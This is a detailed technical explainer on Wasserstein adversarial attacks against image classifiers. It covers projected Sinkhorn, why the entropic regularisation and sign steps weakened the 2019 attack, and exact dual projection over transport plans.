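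But the output lies 0.34 from $w$ in $\ell_2$ distance, farther than the exact projection, which lies 0.28 away. The plan uses the full budget of 0.1, but it moves brightness from the second pixel to the first and some of it back. A plan without this exchange would reach the same image using only 0.067, so a third of the budget is wasted. At $\gamma = 0.1$ the output is (0.510, 0.401, 0.090), with a true Wasserstein distance of about 0.099, so almost none of the budget is wasted.

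The guarantee assumes the algorithm has converged. If the algorithm stops early, the row sums and the transport cost are only approximately right. The function released with *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterates* (Wong, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) stops after 50 rounds by default.

### Local transport plans

Even with $2n + 1$ unknowns, each round has to add up all $n^2$ entries of the plan. To reduce this work, Wong and colleagues let mass move only within a $k$ by $k$ window around each pixel, mostly using $k = 5$. Each row of the plan then has at most 25 nonzero entries, compared with 784 for an MNIST digit and 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 photograph without the window. The number of operations per round falls from order $n^2$ to order $nk^2$, which for a fixed window grows in proportion to the size of the image.

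The 5-by-5 window also makes the attack efficient to run on graphics processors. The transport cost of a move depends only on its direction and length, so the same 25 costs apply at every pixel. This turns the sums in the updates into convolutions, a core operation in most image classifiers, which graphics processors compute quickly. The window also saves memory, because a table with 25 entries per pixel value is about 123 times smaller than the full plan for a CIFAR-10 photograph. A 7-by-7 window would need roughly twice as much memory and computation.

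Any transport plan that respects the window is also valid for the full problem, so the attacked image stays inside the original Wasserstein ball. However, the restriction can make the attack weaker.

How much the 5-by-5 limit weakens the attack depends on the image. Suppose an attacker wants to take 0.1 from the first pixel of a row and add it to the fifth. A 5-by-5 plan can't move brightness four pixels directly, but the attacker can move 0.1 from the first pixel to the third and another 0.1 from the third to the fifth. The third pixel is unchanged, and the total transport cost is 0.4, the same as for the direct move. This works only if the third pixel starts with at least 0.1, which it usually does in a photograph. The background around an MNIST digit is black, so no brightness can land more than two rows or columns beyond the pen stroke, however large the Wasserstein radius.

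### A full step of the attack

With the projection in place, the rest of the attack is ordinary PGD. Each step goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss and add 0.1 to every pixel where it is positive, and subtract 0.1 where it is negative.
2. Divide the image by the original's total mass, apply projected Sinkhorn, and multiply by the original mass again.
3. Clip every pixel to the range from 0 to 1.

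The attack first takes the sign step used in $\ell_\infty$ attacks. On an MNIST image, changing each of the 784 pixels by 0.1 adds up to a total change of about 78, which is most of the mass of a digit whose pixel values sum to 100. A single step therefore usually lands far outside a Wasserstein ball of radius 0.1, and the projection back onto the ball largely determines what the attacked image looks like.

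The third operation also comes from $\ell_p$ attacks, where it is harmless. In a Wasserstein attack, however, it can remove mass, and Hu and colleagues later showed that it can push an image out of the ball.

### Growing the radius until the classifier fails

Wong and colleagues start with a small radius and increase it during the attack until the classifier gets the image wrong. Most evaluations fix the radius and count how many images the classifier still gets right. The attack runs for up to 200 PGD iterations on MNIST and 400 on CIFAR-10.

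Each image then has a radius at which it first fails. An image that fails at 0.4 counts as correct at 0.3 and as wrong at 0.5, so one run per image gives adversarial accuracy at every radius. The attacker also keeps its progress when the radius grows, because the larger ball contains the smaller one.

This saves a lot of computation, which matters because each iteration contains its own inner loop. An MNIST image that is still classified correctly after all 200 iterations requires about 17,000 Sinkhorn rounds. Hu and colleagues ran the attack on the whole MNIST test set in 34 minutes on one graphics processor. The average radius needed to fool a standard model was 0.443.

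The attack spends only a few iterations at each radius, so the recorded value is an upper limit on the smallest radius that would work. A longer search at a smaller radius might have succeeded. There is a hint of this in the MNIST results. Wong and colleagues report that the attack fools a standard model 50% of the time at $\epsilon = 0.5$. When Wu and colleagues ran projected Sinkhorn on the same network with the radius fixed at 0.5, accuracy fell to 40.1%, meaning the network misclassified about 60% of the images. The two experiments may differ in other ways, such as the number of iterations.

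### The 2019 results

Wong and colleagues tested ordinary classifiers and two kinds of model with some resistance to $\ell_\infty$ attacks. One kind rounds every pixel to black or white before classifying the image (binarisation). The other has a mathematical guarantee, or certificate, against small $\ell_\infty$ changes. The table gives accuracy in percent. The results are from 2019, and later attacks are stronger.

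| Model | Unaltered images | Attacked images | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 94.7 | 3 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$-certified | 66 | 61 | 0.1 |
| MNIST, standard | 99 | 4 | 1.0 |
| MNIST, binarised | 99 | 14 | 1.0 |
| MNIST, $\ell_\infty$-certified | 98 | 48 | 1.0 |

The MNIST figures come from the notes that Wong and colleagues published with their code. In the paper itself, they report that the attack fools the standard model 94% of the time at this radius, which would leave about 6% accuracy instead of 4%.

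The main result, a drop in accuracy from 94.7% to 3%, showed that standard classifiers are vulnerable to changes that only move brightness around. But the radius was large, and Wu and colleagues later used radii at least twenty times smaller.

On MNIST, a radius of 1.0 is about enough to shift a digit by 5% of the image width, but Hu and colleagues found that a standard model still classified 97.8% of such shifted digits correctly. The ball contains many harmless changes, and the attack has to search for those that cause misclassification.

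Binarisation was a poor defence against this attack. Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so an $\ell_\infty$ attacker who can change each by at most 0.3 will rarely push one across the halfway point. A Wasserstein attacker has no limit per pixel and can move all of a white pixel's brightness to a black neighbour. Once a pixel crosses the halfway point, binarisation rounds it the rest of the way.

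The certified CIFAR-10 model is more puzzling. It kept 92% of its correct answers under attack, while the standard model kept 3%, even though its certificate covers a different threat model. It was also almost 29 points less accurate than the standard model on unaltered images. Some of the resistance may be real. A change spread thinly over many pixels is small in $\ell_\infty$ distance, and entropic regularisation favours such changes, so the certified model may have been especially well suited to resisting this attack. On MNIST, at ten times the radius, the certified model lost half of its accuracy.

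### What γ does to the attack

Wong and colleagues used $\gamma = 1/1000$ on MNIST and $1/3000$ on CIFAR-10. Wu and colleagues reran the attack with smaller values against the same standard models:

| Dataset and radius | $\gamma$ | Rounds per projection | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1/1000 | 85 | 78.0% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1/1500 | 112 | 58.2% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1/2000 | numerical failure | – |
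| CIFAR-10, 0.005 | 1/3000 | 33 | 85.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.005 | 1/10000 | 79 | 65.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.005 | 1/20000 | numerical failure | – |

A smaller $\gamma$ makes the attack stronger but slower, and if $\gamma$ is too small, the computation fails numerically. On MNIST, this happens at values only slightly below the original setting.

Overflow in the column update may be one cause of the breakdown. The update contains $e^{w_j/\gamma}$, which overflows in single precision once the exponent reaches about 88. In a thin digit with a total mass of 20, a white pixel has a scaled value of 0.05, so its exponent is 50 at $\gamma = 1/1000$ and 100 at $\gamma = 1/2000$. An implementation could avoid this overflow by working with the logarithm of the Lambert function's argument, but the number of rounds would still grow.

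The regularisation also visibly affects the perturbations. Wong and colleagues noticed that their perturbations followed the content of the image. On a handwritten 6, the changes stayed around the pen stroke, while an $\ell_\infty$ attack also altered the empty background. They saw this as a benefit of the threat model, which does explain some of the effect on digits, because black pixels contain no brightness to move. But Wu and colleagues attribute the outlines mainly to a large $\gamma$, which makes every pixel spread some of its brightness to its neighbours. In a flat area these exchanges cancel out, but at an edge there is a net flow from the bright side to the dark side, so the perturbation traces the edges. Wu and colleagues reproduced the outlines with a different algorithm by raising its $\gamma$ to 10. At $\gamma = 10^{-3}$, the same algorithm changed only a few scattered pixels.

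## Why was the first attack weak?

The 2019 attack was weak for two reasons. Projected Sinkhorn returned images well inside the Wasserstein ball, so much of the allowed perturbation went unused. The gradient steps between projections were also too small and used only the sign of the gradient. Wu and colleagues studied the first problem, and Hu and colleagues studied the second.

### Testing the projection on its own

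Wu and colleagues tested projected Sinkhorn without a classifier. They drew two random 20-by-20-pixel images, $a$ and $b$, scaled each to a mass of 1, and projected $b$ onto Wasserstein balls around $a$. The two images were 0.797 apart. They then used a linear programming solver to compute the exact distance between $a$ and each projected image.

The right answers are known in advance. If the radius is 0.5, $b$ lies outside the ball, so its projection must lie on the boundary, at a distance of 0.5. If the radius is 1, $b$ is already inside, so the projection should leave it where it is. Wu lists the results for four values of the regularisation weight $\gamma$:

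| $\gamma$ | Distance, radius 0.5 | Rounds | Distance, radius 1 | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 0.267 | 28 | 0.356 | 21 |
| 1/5000 | 0.402 | 44 | 0.498 | 111 |
| 1/10000 | 0.437 | 205 | 0.555 | 197 |
| 1/20000 | numerical failure | – | numerical failure | – |
| correct answer | 0.500 | – | 0.797 | – |

The results for radius 1 are more worrying because the image needed no correction, yet projected Sinkhorn moved it at least 30% closer to the centre. At $\gamma = 1/1000$, the value Wong and colleagues used on MNIST, it moved the image more than halfway there. Wu and colleagues' two replacement methods, one of them based on dual projection, gave the correct answer to three decimal places in both cases.

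### Why the entropy term takes over

Projected Sinkhorn minimises half the squared distance between its output $z$ and the image $w$ that the attacker wants to project, plus the entropy term, weighted by $\gamma$. The output is close to the true projection only if the entropy term has little influence.

Wu and colleagues show how this can fail with a uniform image, in which all $n$ pixels equal $1/n$. Suppose $w$ and the original $x$ are both this image. The correct output is $z = x$, which makes the first term zero, and the obvious plan leaves all the mass in place. That plan has $n$ entries of $1/n$, so its entropy sum is

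$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{n} \log \frac{1}{n} = -\log n .$$

This is the highest value the sum can take here. Spreading every pixel's mass over the whole image would lower it to $-2 \log n$. So the objective improves when mass moves unnecessarily, and the first term, which should be zero, is too small to prevent this.

The movements largely cancel out only in a uniform image, where the output still looks right. The movements also use up budget, as the exchange in the three-pixel row did, and leave less for moving the image towards $w$.

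The 400-pixel test shows how unequal the two terms can be. When 400 pixels share a mass of 1, each holds about 0.0025, so squared differences are tiny. For two random images like $a$ and $b$, the first term averages only about 0.0008 even if the output stays at $a$. The test allowed mass to spread within a 5-by-5 window, which can lower the entropy term by up to $\gamma \log 25$. This is 0.0032 at $\gamma = 1/1000$ and still 0.0003 at $\gamma = 1/10000$.

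### How small steps get pulled back

The entropy term is most harmful when $w$ is close to $x$, because the first term is then smallest. PGD with small steps produces such images and projects after every step.

A two-pixel image shows the effect. Let $x = (0.5, 0.5)$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, and suppose the gradient always points towards a brighter second pixel. Each step subtracts $s$ from the first pixel and adds $s$ to the second. With an exact projection, the attack would reach $(0.4, 0.6)$, the edge of the ball, and stay there.

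With the regularised projection, the plan moves some mass forward, from the first pixel to the second, and some mass back. Together the two flows use the full budget of 0.1, but only their difference $d$ changes the image. If a step brings the image to a small displacement $t$ from the centre, the projection shrinks it to about

$$d = \frac{t}{1 + 5.6\,\gamma} .$$

At $\gamma = 0.5$, only 26% of the displacement survives. The next step adds $s$, the next projection shrinks the total again, and the attack stalls where the two effects balance, at roughly $d = 0.18\,s/\gamma$. This approximation holds near the centre. Solving the problem exactly gives:

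| Step $s$ | $\gamma$ | Distance at which the attack stalls (limit 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.004 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.035 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.080 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.018 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.096 |

Running the attack for longer does not help. The attacker has to take larger steps or reduce $\gamma$.

Wu and colleagues saw the same behaviour on photographs from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. At a radius of 0.005, PGD with projected Sinkhorn made almost no progress with step sizes of 0.01 and 0.001. Step sizes of 0.1 and 1 did lower accuracy, but the loss rose unevenly and stayed well below what their own attacks reached. A step size of 1 was stronger than 0.1 on the first batch of images but often caused numerical overflow on later ones, so they used 0.1. Dual projection worked best in these tests with a step size of 0.01, at which projected Sinkhorn had stalled.

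### Why a smaller γ was not enough

Reducing $\gamma$ deals with the cause of the error directly, but the computation fails before the error is gone. In the 400-pixel test, it failed at $\gamma = 1/20000$. At the last value that worked, the output for radius 0.5 was still 13% short of the boundary.

Larger images also need a smaller $\gamma$. For ImageNet, Wu and colleagues went down to 1/100000 and 1/200000, far below the 2019 settings for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the computation failed at 1/1000000. The scaling of each image to a mass of 1 is a likelier main cause than the $\log n$ in the uniform-image example, which they use to explain the trend. An ImageNet photograph has 49 times as many pixel values as a CIFAR-10 image, so the same change to a pixel becomes about 49 times smaller after scaling, and the squared-distance term shrinks with it. By comparison, $\log n$ grows only from 6.7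 on MNIST to 11.9 on ImageNet.

### The unspent budget

Wu and colleagues measured how much of the budget the attacks used by attacking the first 100 MNIST test images at a radius of 0.5 and then computing the exact distances. Images from projected Sinkhorn were on average only 0.110 from the originals, or 22% of the allowed distance. With dual projection the average was 0.493, which fell to 0.445 after a correction that brought every pixel back into the valid range.

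A result reported for radius 0.5 was therefore closer to a result for radius 0.1. The accuracy figures are consistent with this. With neither attack restricted to the valid pixel range, projected Sinkhorn at radius 0.5 left the standard MNIST network with 40.1% accuracy, and dual projection at radius 0.1 left it with 42.6%. The comparison is rough because 0.110 is an average and some images moved further than others, but it suggests that unused budget accounts for much of the gap between the two attacks on MNIST.

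Hu and colleagues also noticed the unspent budget, but they kept the entropic regularisation and changed the step instead.

### A larger step

The 2019 attack uses a step of 0.1 in ordinary pixel values, but its projection works on an image scaled so that its pixel values add up to 1. Scaling shrinks the step to 0.001 for a digit whose pixel values add up to 100, and to 0.000065 for a CIFAR-10 photograph whose values add up to 1,536.

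In the two-pixel example, at the point where the attack stalls, the flow forward exceeds the flow back by a factor of roughly $e^{4s/\gamma}$, with $s$ measured on the scaled image. The same factor applies to any two neighbouring pixels of similar brightness that the step pushes in opposite directions. With the 2019 settings, the factor is about 55 for the digit but only 2.2 for the photograph, so in the photograph nearly half as much mass flows back as forward. When the step pushes two neighbouring pixels in the same direction, the flows between them cancel almost completely at any step size, which wastes budget on digits too.

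Hu and colleagues define the step size on the scaled image and set it to 0.06, so the most strongly affected pixel changes by 6% of the image's total mass. This is 60 times the original step for the digit and hundreds of times the original step for the photograph.

Beyond a certain point, the exact step size makes little difference. Hu and colleagues attacked an MNIST model they had trained against their own attack, using steps of 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08. At the second-smallest radius they list, accuracy was 72%, 68%, 67% and 67% respectively, while the running time rose from 1.8 to 3 hours. Steps above 0.08 caused numerical problems. At very small radii they reduce the step to half the radius, because a larger step only slows the projection down.

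### A better direction

Wong and colleagues also used only the sign of the gradient, so a pixel with a strong effect on the loss got a step of the same size as one with almost no effect. This does little harm to an attack in an $\ell_\infty$ ball, where each pixel has its own limit. In a Wasserstein ball, all pixels share one transport budget, so changing unimportant pixels leaves less of it for important ones.

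Suppose five pixels in a row each have brightness 0.2, the budget is 0.1, and the gradient is $(0.1, -0.1, 1, -1, 0.1)$. The best use of the budget is to move 0.1 from the fourth pixel to the third, which raises the loss by about 0.2.

A sign step of 0.2 gives $(0.4, 0, 0.4, 0, 0.4)$. Its exact projection is $(0.233, 0.15, 0.233, 0.15, 0.233)$, which spreads the budget over the whole row and raises the loss by only about 0.095. As long as the gradient stays the same, further sign steps lead back to this image. If the attacker instead steps along the gradient, scaled so that the largest change is again 0.2, the result is $(0.22, 0.18, 0.4, 0, 0.22)$. The nearest allowed image is then $(0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.2)$, which is the best available.

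The projection was exact in both cases, so the direction alone weakened the attack. Hu and colleagues chose the $\ell_2$-normalised gradient, which keeps the relative sizes of the entries, because work on $\ell_p$ norms had already shown that sign steps give weaker attacks. They scaled it so that its largest entry matched that of the sign step.

### Separating step size from direction

Hu and colleagues then added the two changes one at a time and attacked models that Wong and colleagues had trained to resist the 2019 attack. They state each radius multiplied by the number of pixels in the image. The table gives accuracy in percent:

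| Model and attack | $\epsilon \times$ pixels = 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2019 attack | 94 | 91 | 83 |
| MNIST, larger step | 88 | 69 | 12 |
| MNIST, larger step and $\ell_2$ direction | 39 | 8 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, 2019 attack | 82 | 81 | 80 |
| CIFAR-10, larger step | 55 | 23 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, larger step and $\ell_2$ direction | 20 | 9 | 1 |

An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the first column corresponds to a radius of about 0.13. Hu and colleagues do not say whether the CIFAR-10 count includes the three colour channels, so the radii for those figures are uncertain.

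In the first column, the larger step lowers accuracy by 6 points on MNIST and 27 on CIFAR-10. This fits the calculation above, in which the original step was much too small for a photograph but less so for a digit. The new direction lowers accuracy by another 49 points on MNIST and 35 on CIFAR-10. At the largest radius in the table, the larger step alone is nearly enough. An attack with a large radius can waste some of it and still succeed, so a good direction matters most when the radius is small.

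No row of the ablation combines the new direction with the original step size, so some of the gain credited to direction may come from step size. *attack_cifar_baseline.py*, the script that Hu and colleagues released for CIFAR-10, has a setting for an "enhanced" sign step with a size of 0.04, while the gradient step is 0.06. If the middle rows used that setting, the last change altered both direction and size. A sign step changes every pixel by the full amount, though, so even 0.04 gives a very large step overall.

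Hu and colleagues also compared the original and new steps using the same projection, their constrained Sinkhorn projection, which enforces the valid pixel range. On a standard MNIST model, the average radius needed to fool the classifier was 0.460 with the original step and 0.135 with the new one. The original attack, which used the original step with a different projection, needed 0.443, so changing the projection alone did not make the attack stronger.

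### How the two causes interact

A large step partly makes up for a poor projection. It puts $w$ far from the ball, where the squared-distance term outweighs the entropy term, so the projected image ends up close to the boundary. This is why Hu, Swaminathan and colleagues (2020) could strengthen the attack so much without reducing $\gamma$. Their released code, *improved_wasserstein*, recreates the 2019 attack on MNIST by changing only the type and size of the step, with the regularisation kept at 1/1000.

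The overlap also complicates the comparison between projected Sinkhorn and dual projection. Wu and colleagues ran projected Sinkhorn with the original sign step, but for dual projection they divided the gradient by its largest entry, which preserves its direction. The dual projection attack therefore had a better step as well as a better projection, so the difference in accuracy cannot all be due to the projection. The 400-pixel test does not have this problem, because both methods projected the same image.

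It is hard to say how much each cause contributed overall. Testing projected Sinkhorn with the gradient's true direction and a range of $\gamma$ values would help, but neither paper reports such tests.

### Why the perturbations traced edges

The wasted budget appeared in the attacked images as perturbations that followed the outlines of objects. A row of six pixels shows how a large $\gamma$ produces these outlines.

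Let the row be $(0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 1, 1, 1)$, a dark area next to a bright one. Suppose each pixel sends 10% of its brightness to each neighbour, as a strongly regularised plan might. Within the dark area, every pixel receives as much as it gives away, and the same is true within the bright area. Only the two pixels at the edge change. The dark one receives 0.1 from its bright neighbour and sends back 0.02, so the perturbation is

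$$(0,\ 0,\ 0.08,\ -0.08,\ 0,\ 0) .$$

In effect, the transport plan has slightly blurred the image, and the outline marks only the edge. The calculation didn't use the classifier, so an outline of this kind contains no information about which parts of the image affect the classifier's prediction.

The blur also wastes most of the attacker's budget. The plan moves a total of 0.6 by one pixel, which uses a budget of 0.6, but the new row is only 0.08 from the original in Wasserstein distance, so a budget of 0.08 would have been enough. About 87% of the movement consists of exchanges that cancel out.

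Wu and colleagues reproduced the outlines by raising $\gamma$ in their Frank–Wolfe attack. They also found that dual projection, which has no entropy term, gave sparse perturbations that did not follow the shapes in the image.

The step size also affects how the perturbations look. To make the outlines from projected Sinkhorn easy to see, Wu and colleagues used small steps of 0.01 and ran the attack for 1,000 iterations. With the usual step of 0.1, the perturbations were often blurry and did not always show clear shapes, though they still covered far more pixels than those from dual projection. The projection also pulls small steps back most strongly, so the clearest outlines came from the setting in which the attack made the least progress.

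## How can the projection be exact?

Wong and colleagues approximated the projection because they thought an exact one would take too much computation. Wu and colleagues made exact projection practical by searching for a transport plan instead of an image, because the constraints on a plan are simple enough to handle exactly.

### Searching over transport plans

Checking whether an image is allowed requires solving a large linear program, but checking a transport plan requires only addition, to confirm that its rows have the right sums and its total transport cost is within the budget.

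The reformulated attack therefore treats $\Pi$ as the unknown and reads the attacked image off its column sums, $z_j = \sum_i \Pi_{ij}$. The problem becomes

$$\max_{\Pi \ge 0} \ \text{loss}(\Pi^\top \mathbf{1},\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j \Pi_{ij} = x_i, \quad \sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij} C_{ij} \le \delta ,$$

where $\Pi^\top \mathbf{1}$ is the list of column sums. The columns no longer have a target, because whatever they add up to is the new image. Apart from non-negativity, that leaves $n$ fixed row sums and one inequality for the budget.

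Both versions of the problem allow the same images, if we set aside the pixel-range constraint, which Wu and colleagues enforce with a correction at the end. Every image inside the Wasserstein ball has an optimal plan, which satisfies the constraints above. Conversely, the distance from $x$ to a plan's column sums is never more than the plan's cost, so every allowed plan produces an image inside the ball. Many plans can produce the same image, but the loss depends only on the image.

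The gradient carries over easily. The entry $\Pi_{ij}$ affects only pixel $j$ of the new image, so the loss responds to it at the rate $g_j$, where $g$ is the ordinary gradient with respect to the image. Hence

$$\nabla_\Pi \,\text{loss} = \mathbf{1} g^\top ,$$

a table in which every row is a copy of $g$. The attacker computes $g$ exactly as in any other attack. It is as if the classifier had one extra linear layer at the front that adds up columns.

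The row sums are fixed, so sending a little more of pixel $i$'s brightness to pixel $j$ lowers $\Pi_{ii}$ and raises $\Pi_{ij}$ by the same amount. This changes the loss at the rate $g_j - g_i$, so only gradient differences within a row matter.

### Projecting a plan is not the same as projecting an image

A step of size $\eta$ adds $\eta g$ to every row of the current plan. The result is a table $G$ that usually breaks the constraints, and the projection replaces it with the nearest allowed plan:

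$$\min_{\Pi \ge 0} \ \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{i,j} (\Pi_{ij} - G_{ij})^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j \Pi_{ij} = x_i, \quad \sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij} C_{ij} \le \delta .$$

This projection differs from the one that Wong and colleagues approximated. It finds the nearest plan, judged by its entries, instead of the nearest image, judged by its pixels, so the same gradient step can lead to a different image.

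For the row of five equally bright pixels in the previous section, one step along the gradient and an exact projection in image space gave the best allowed image, $(0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.2)$. The same step in plan space gives $(0.2, 0.195, 0.3, 0.105, 0.2)$, because the nearest plan also moves 0.005 of brightness from the second pixel to the third. One more step removes this extra movement and reaches the best image.

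The new method can compute the image-space projection exactly. In the 400-pixel test, Wu and colleagues did this by running PGD over plans until the column sums came as close as possible to the target image. This requires a full optimisation for every projection, whereas an attack that searches over plans from the start needs only the plan-space projection.

### Dykstra's algorithm

General quadratic programming solvers are also too slow for this projection, so Wu and colleagues first tried Dykstra's algorithm, which handles two sets of constraints by projecting onto each in turn.

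Here one set contains the non-negative tables with the right row sums, and the other contains the tables whose transport cost is at most $\delta$. Both projections are easy on their own. The row sums take some sorting, which dual projection also uses. For the budget, the attacker subtracts just enough of the cost matrix to bring the cost down to $\delta$:

$$\Pi \ \leftarrow\ \Pi - \frac{\max\left(\sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij} C_{ij} - \delta,\ 0\right)}{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}^2}\; C .$$

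Simply alternating between the two projections finds a point in both sets, but not necessarily the one nearest the starting point. *On Dykstra's algorithm* (Bauschke, Burachik and colleagues, 2020) gives an example. One set contains the points with $b \le 0$, the other contains the points with $a + b \le 0$, and the starting point is $(a, b) = (1, 1)$. Projecting onto the first set gives $(1, 0)$, and projecting that onto the second gives $(0.5, -0.5)$. This point lies in both sets, so the alternation stops there, but $(0, 0)$ also lies in both and is closer to the start.

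Dykstra's algorithm corrects this by storing the displacement from each projection and adding it back before projecting onto the same set again. In the example, the next rounds end at $(0.25, -0.25)$ and $(0.125, -0.125)$, and the sequence converges to $(0, 0)$.

The algorithm's weakness is that it is slow. Wu tested it on a random 100-by-100 plan for a 10-by-10-pixel image. The error took a few hundred iterations to begin shrinking at a steady rate, which was still not fast. An MNIST plan has 61 times as many entries, and the attack would have to run the algorithm at every step.

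The running time is also hard to predict. Bauschke and colleagues proved that, for a line and a square, the algorithm can stay at the same point for arbitrarily many rounds before moving on. Vestini and Kempf (2025), in *Fast-Forwarding Stalling in Dykstra's Algorithm*, found a formula for the length of such a stall when all the constraints are linear, which lets a program skip it. In their example this saved 14 rounds. The constraints on a transport plan are linear too, but skipping stalls would not speed up the slow, gradual progress that Wu observed.

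### Putting a price on the budget

The budget is the only constraint that connects different rows of the plan. Without it, the attacker could project each row separately. Dual projection removes the connection by replacing the budget limit with a price $\psi \ge 0$ per unit of transport cost:

$$D(\psi) = \min_{\Pi \ge 0,\ \Pi \mathbf{1} = x} \ \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{i,j} (\Pi_{ij} - G_{ij})^2 + \psi \Big( \sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij} C_{ij} - \delta \Big) .$$

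Completing the square turns this back into a projection. Apart from terms that do not contain $\Pi$, the objective equals

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{i,j} \big( \Pi_{ij} - (G_{ij} - \psi C_{ij}) \big)^2 .$$

For a given $\psi$, the attacker subtracts $\psi C$ from $G$ and finds the nearest table with the right row sums. The subtraction leaves the diagonal entries unchanged, because $C$ is zero where brightness stays in place, and it reduces the entries for long moves the most.

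Each row is now a separate problem: find the nearest non-negative vector with sum $x_i$. The set of such vectors is a simplex. Write $h$ for row $i$ of $G - \psi C$. The solution subtracts one number $\tau$ from every entry and replaces negative results with zero:

$$\Pi_{ij} = \max(h_j - \tau,\ 0) .$$

Carreira-Perpiñán and Wang (2013), in *Projection onto the probability simplex*, picture the entries as points on a line that all slide together until the positive ones have the required sum. To find $\tau$, sort the entries from largest to smallest, $u_1 \ge u_2 \ge \dots$, and let $\rho$ be the largest $m$ for which

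$$u_m + \frac{1}{m}\Big(x_i - \sum_{k=1}^{m} u_k\Big) > 0 .$$

This $\rho$ is the number of entries that stay positive, and $\tau = \frac{1}{\rho}\big(\sum_{k=1}^{\rho} u_k - x_i\big)$.

Suppose a row is $(0.5, 0.3, -0.2)$ and has to add up to 0.5. The test gives 0.5 for the largest entry, 0.15 for the largest two and −0.23 for all three, so two entries stay positive. Then $\tau = (0.8 - 0.5)/2 = 0.15$, and the projected row is $(0.35, 0.15, 0)$. If a pixel is black, its row has to add up to zero, so every entry is zero.

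The zeros are an important difference from projected Sinkhorn, where the plan's entries are exponentials and never quite reach zero. On the first step from an unaltered image, brightness can move from pixel $i$ to pixel $j$ only if

$$\eta\,(g_j - g_i) > \psi\, C_{ij} .$$

The projection moves pixel mass only where the gain per unit of distance exceeds a threshold, which is the same across the whole image. Moves below the threshold get exactly zero mass, which helps explain why the perturbations from dual projection are so sparse.

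### Finding the right price

The remaining task is to choose $\psi$. The function $D$ is concave, and its slope at $\psi$ is the transport cost of the corresponding plan minus $\delta$, so raising $\psi$ never raises that cost. If the cost is above $\delta$, $\psi$ is too low. If it is below $\delta$, either $\psi$ is too high or it is already zero and the constraint has no effect.

This allows a simple bisection. The attacker keeps an interval that contains the right price, tries the midpoint, and discards the half that the result rules out. The search needs a starting interval, and Wu and colleagues prove that the right price satisfies

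$$0 \le \psi^\star \le \frac{2 \max_{i,j} |G_{ij}| + \max_i x_i}{\min_{i \ne j} C_{ij}} .$$

When $\psi$ is at its upper bound, all the brightness stays in place. Two entries of $G$ can differ by at most $2 \max |G_{ij}|$, so at or above the bound, subtracting $\psi C$ leaves the diagonal entry of row $i$ larger than every other entry in the row by at least $x_i$. If another entry were still positive after the projection, the diagonal entry would exceed it by at least $x_i$, and the row would add up to more than $x_i$, which is not allowed. Every off-diagonal entry is therefore zero, and so is the transport cost. Any larger $\psi$ would give the same plan, so the search can stop at the bound.

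### A two-pixel example

Take an image with one white and one black pixel, $x = (1, 0)$, a cost of 1 for moving between them, and a budget of $\delta = 0.5$. The attack starts with all the brightness in place and adds a step of $(0, 2)$ to both rows, which gives

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} .$$

The second row belongs to the black pixel and becomes $(0, 0)$ at any price. After subtracting the price, the first row is $(1, 2 - \psi)$. Its projection onto the vectors with sum 1 moves

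$$\frac{2 - \psi}{2}, \quad \text{clipped to the range } [0, 1],$$

to the second pixel. At a price of zero, everything moves and the cost is 1, twice the budget. The upper bound is $(2 \times 2 + 1)/1 = 5$, so the bisection starts with the interval from 0 to 5:

| Interval | Price tried | Brightness moved | Price is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 2.5 | 0 | too high |
| 0 to 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.375 | too high |
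| 0 to 1.25 | 0.625 | 0.688 | too low |
| 0.625 to 1.25 | 0.938 | 0.531 | too low |
| 0.938 to 1.25 | 1.094 | 0.453 | too high |

The prices converge to 1. At that price, half of the brightness moves and the cost is exactly 0.5. The projected plan has the rows $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(0, 0)$, and its column sums give the attacked image $(0.5, 0.5)$. The fourteenth price, about 1.00006, gives a cost within 0.0001 of the budget.

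### Why 15 iterations are usually enough

Wu and colleagues stop the search when the interval is at most 0.0001 wide or the transport cost is within 0.0001 of the budget. The upper bound is usually between 2 and 3, because they scale the gradient to keep the entries of $G$ small and the shortest move has a transport cost of 1. Fifteen halvings reduce an interval of width 3 to 0.00009, and an upper bound of 100 would need only 20.

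They also recommend building the final plan from the upper end of the interval, where the cost never exceeds $\delta$. Thousands of rows depend on the same $\psi$, so a tiny error in it can add up to a larger error in the total cost. At the lower end of the interval, that error would push the cost above $\delta$.

Each iteration projects all $n$ rows, and sorting accounts for most of the computation. With a full plan, an iteration takes on the order of $n^2 \log n$ operations. A local plan reduces this to order $n k^2 \log k$. Projected Sinkhorn avoids the logarithm but has no known convergence rate, so there is no comparable guarantee on how many rounds it needs.

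A full plan is still impractical for large photographs. Wu estimates that one for an ImageNet photograph needs roughly 28.1 gigabytes in single precision, too much memory for most graphics processors at the time. That is about a third of the 90 gigabytes given earlier for a single plan over all pixel values, because brightness stays within its colour channel and three smaller plans are enough. With 5-by-5 windows, the plan needs about 15 megabytes. Wu stores it as an ordinary table with 25 columns, so a graphics processor can sort all the rows in parallel. Column sums are harder to compute in this format, but the bisection does not use them.

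A better search could reduce the number of iterations further. *Fast projection onto the intersection of simplex and singly linear constraint* (Zhou and Liu, 2023) studies the same problem for a single row. It replaces bisection with a secant method, which draws a straight line through two tested multipliers to estimate where the transport cost meets the limit. In their experiments, this was faster than both a Newton-type method and the commercial solver Gurobi. The method should also work for a full transport plan, because the total cost is piecewise linear in the multiplier, as it is for one row. The saving would be small, though, since 15 iterations are already enough.

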